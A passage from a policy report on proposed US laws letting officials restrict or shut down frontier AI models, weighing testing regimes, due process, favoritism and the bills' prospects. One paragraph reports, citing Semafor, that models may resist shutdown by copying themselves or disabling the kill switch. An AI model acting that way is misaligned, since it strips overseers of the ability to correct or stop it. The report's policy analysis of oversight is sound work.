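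### Testing before release

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something closer to a licensing system on June 10 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares frontier models to airplanes. A qualified third party would test each large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable based on those tests.

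Mandatory testing would give officials evidence they may lack in an emergency under either House bill. According to Anthropic's page on the proposal, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. Amodei also wants protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, but in his essay he does not name the agency, say how long a block could last, or describe how an appeal would work.

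Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, focuses on procedure. It calls for written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, fixed timelines and an appeal. Officials would report a jailbreak to the developer in confidence, as security researchers do with software flaws, and restrict the model only if the repair failed. Congress would also create a common rating system for jailbreaks, so that officials and developers meant the same thing by "severe".

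Before officials could restrict an American model that runs only on its developer's computers, Maldonado would require them to show that no open-weight or foreign system already has the same ability. Under this test, Anthropic's result with Kimi K2.7 would have been a strong defense. The test makes sense if officials want to keep an ability from foreign spies, but less sense for a model that acts on its own, because a dangerous system abroad does not make a second one at home any safer.

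The Center for American Progress accepts that a President may need a temporary power to restrict models, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. An override would be hard to use because the President could veto it. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure and sending it to the President. Congress would have more control if an order expired unless Congress approved it. Justice Frankfurter left room for that design in the steel seizure case, but neither House bill includes it.

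### The case against giving anyone this power

The most serious danger is political favoritism. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee whose department sent the June letter. The Center for American Progress imagines a President stopping one company's model while allowing that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the June order a "significant escalation in the politicization of AI", according to Just Security. A statute could make favoritism worse by giving a biased official a much stronger legal position than Lutnick had.

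Supporters can reply that the government already restricts models, and does so with fewer rules. A written finding would give a judge something to check, and prompt notice to Congress would let members of the other party see the order. This is a good argument for a statute but a weaker one for this bill's exact text. A developer that claimed the Secretary was punishing it for criticizing the President might have to wait for a final order, because its complaint would concern the Secretary's motives, not the law or his authority. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a court or an independent board review provisional orders within days, though a board would help only if the President could not easily replace its members.

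The power could also be used to control speech. An official who can halt a model can demand changes before allowing it back, and the Center for American Progress fears secret demands about what a model may say. Both bills limit this by defining the danger mainly as deaths, damage and loss of control, so a chatbot's political opinions would not justify an order. The FRONTIER Act also requires an order to state the conditions for lifting it. But the public would not see a provisional order, and its conditions might go further than the danger required.

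The bill's restrictions on deployment cover publishing model weights. The test that Judge Fletcher applied to the encryption rules requires prompt review by a judge. If a court treated the weights as speech, 45 days without ordinary court review would be hard to defend under that test.

A shutdown order may fail. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, and an American order does not bind a Chinese developer. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that models may resist shutdown by copying themselves or disabling the switch. These are reasons to act early, which the FRONTIER Act allows because it covers development and internal use as well as release. They are stronger objections to a bill that allows action only after an incident.

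Critics also suspect that large developers want rules that smaller ones can't afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei would face this accusation. His proposed thresholds would spare small companies, but a growing competitor would face heavy costs once it crossed them. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a supporter of the Kill Switch Act argues that reliable shutdown controls would help companies win customers and release products faster. If that is true, many companies should build the controls without a law, but the government would still lack the power to order their use.

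### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They take over in January, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted to pass it before the new Congress began. In September Senator Rand Paul blocked fellow Republican John Kennedy's attempt to pass a kill switch bill quickly in the Senate, according to *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026).

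The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. As introduced, it would block new state rules on frontier developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. Trahan published a revised outline on November 19 that would let states keep stricter laws. A week later, she had not released new bill text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may go ahead without him.

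Eastland reports that the annual defense bill will probably pass first, but that the AI measures leaders have agreed to add to it concern chips and chipmaking equipment. None of these measures would let an official halt a model. The original version of one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licenses for China by joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

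President Trump could veto a bill that limited his own power over AI models. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.
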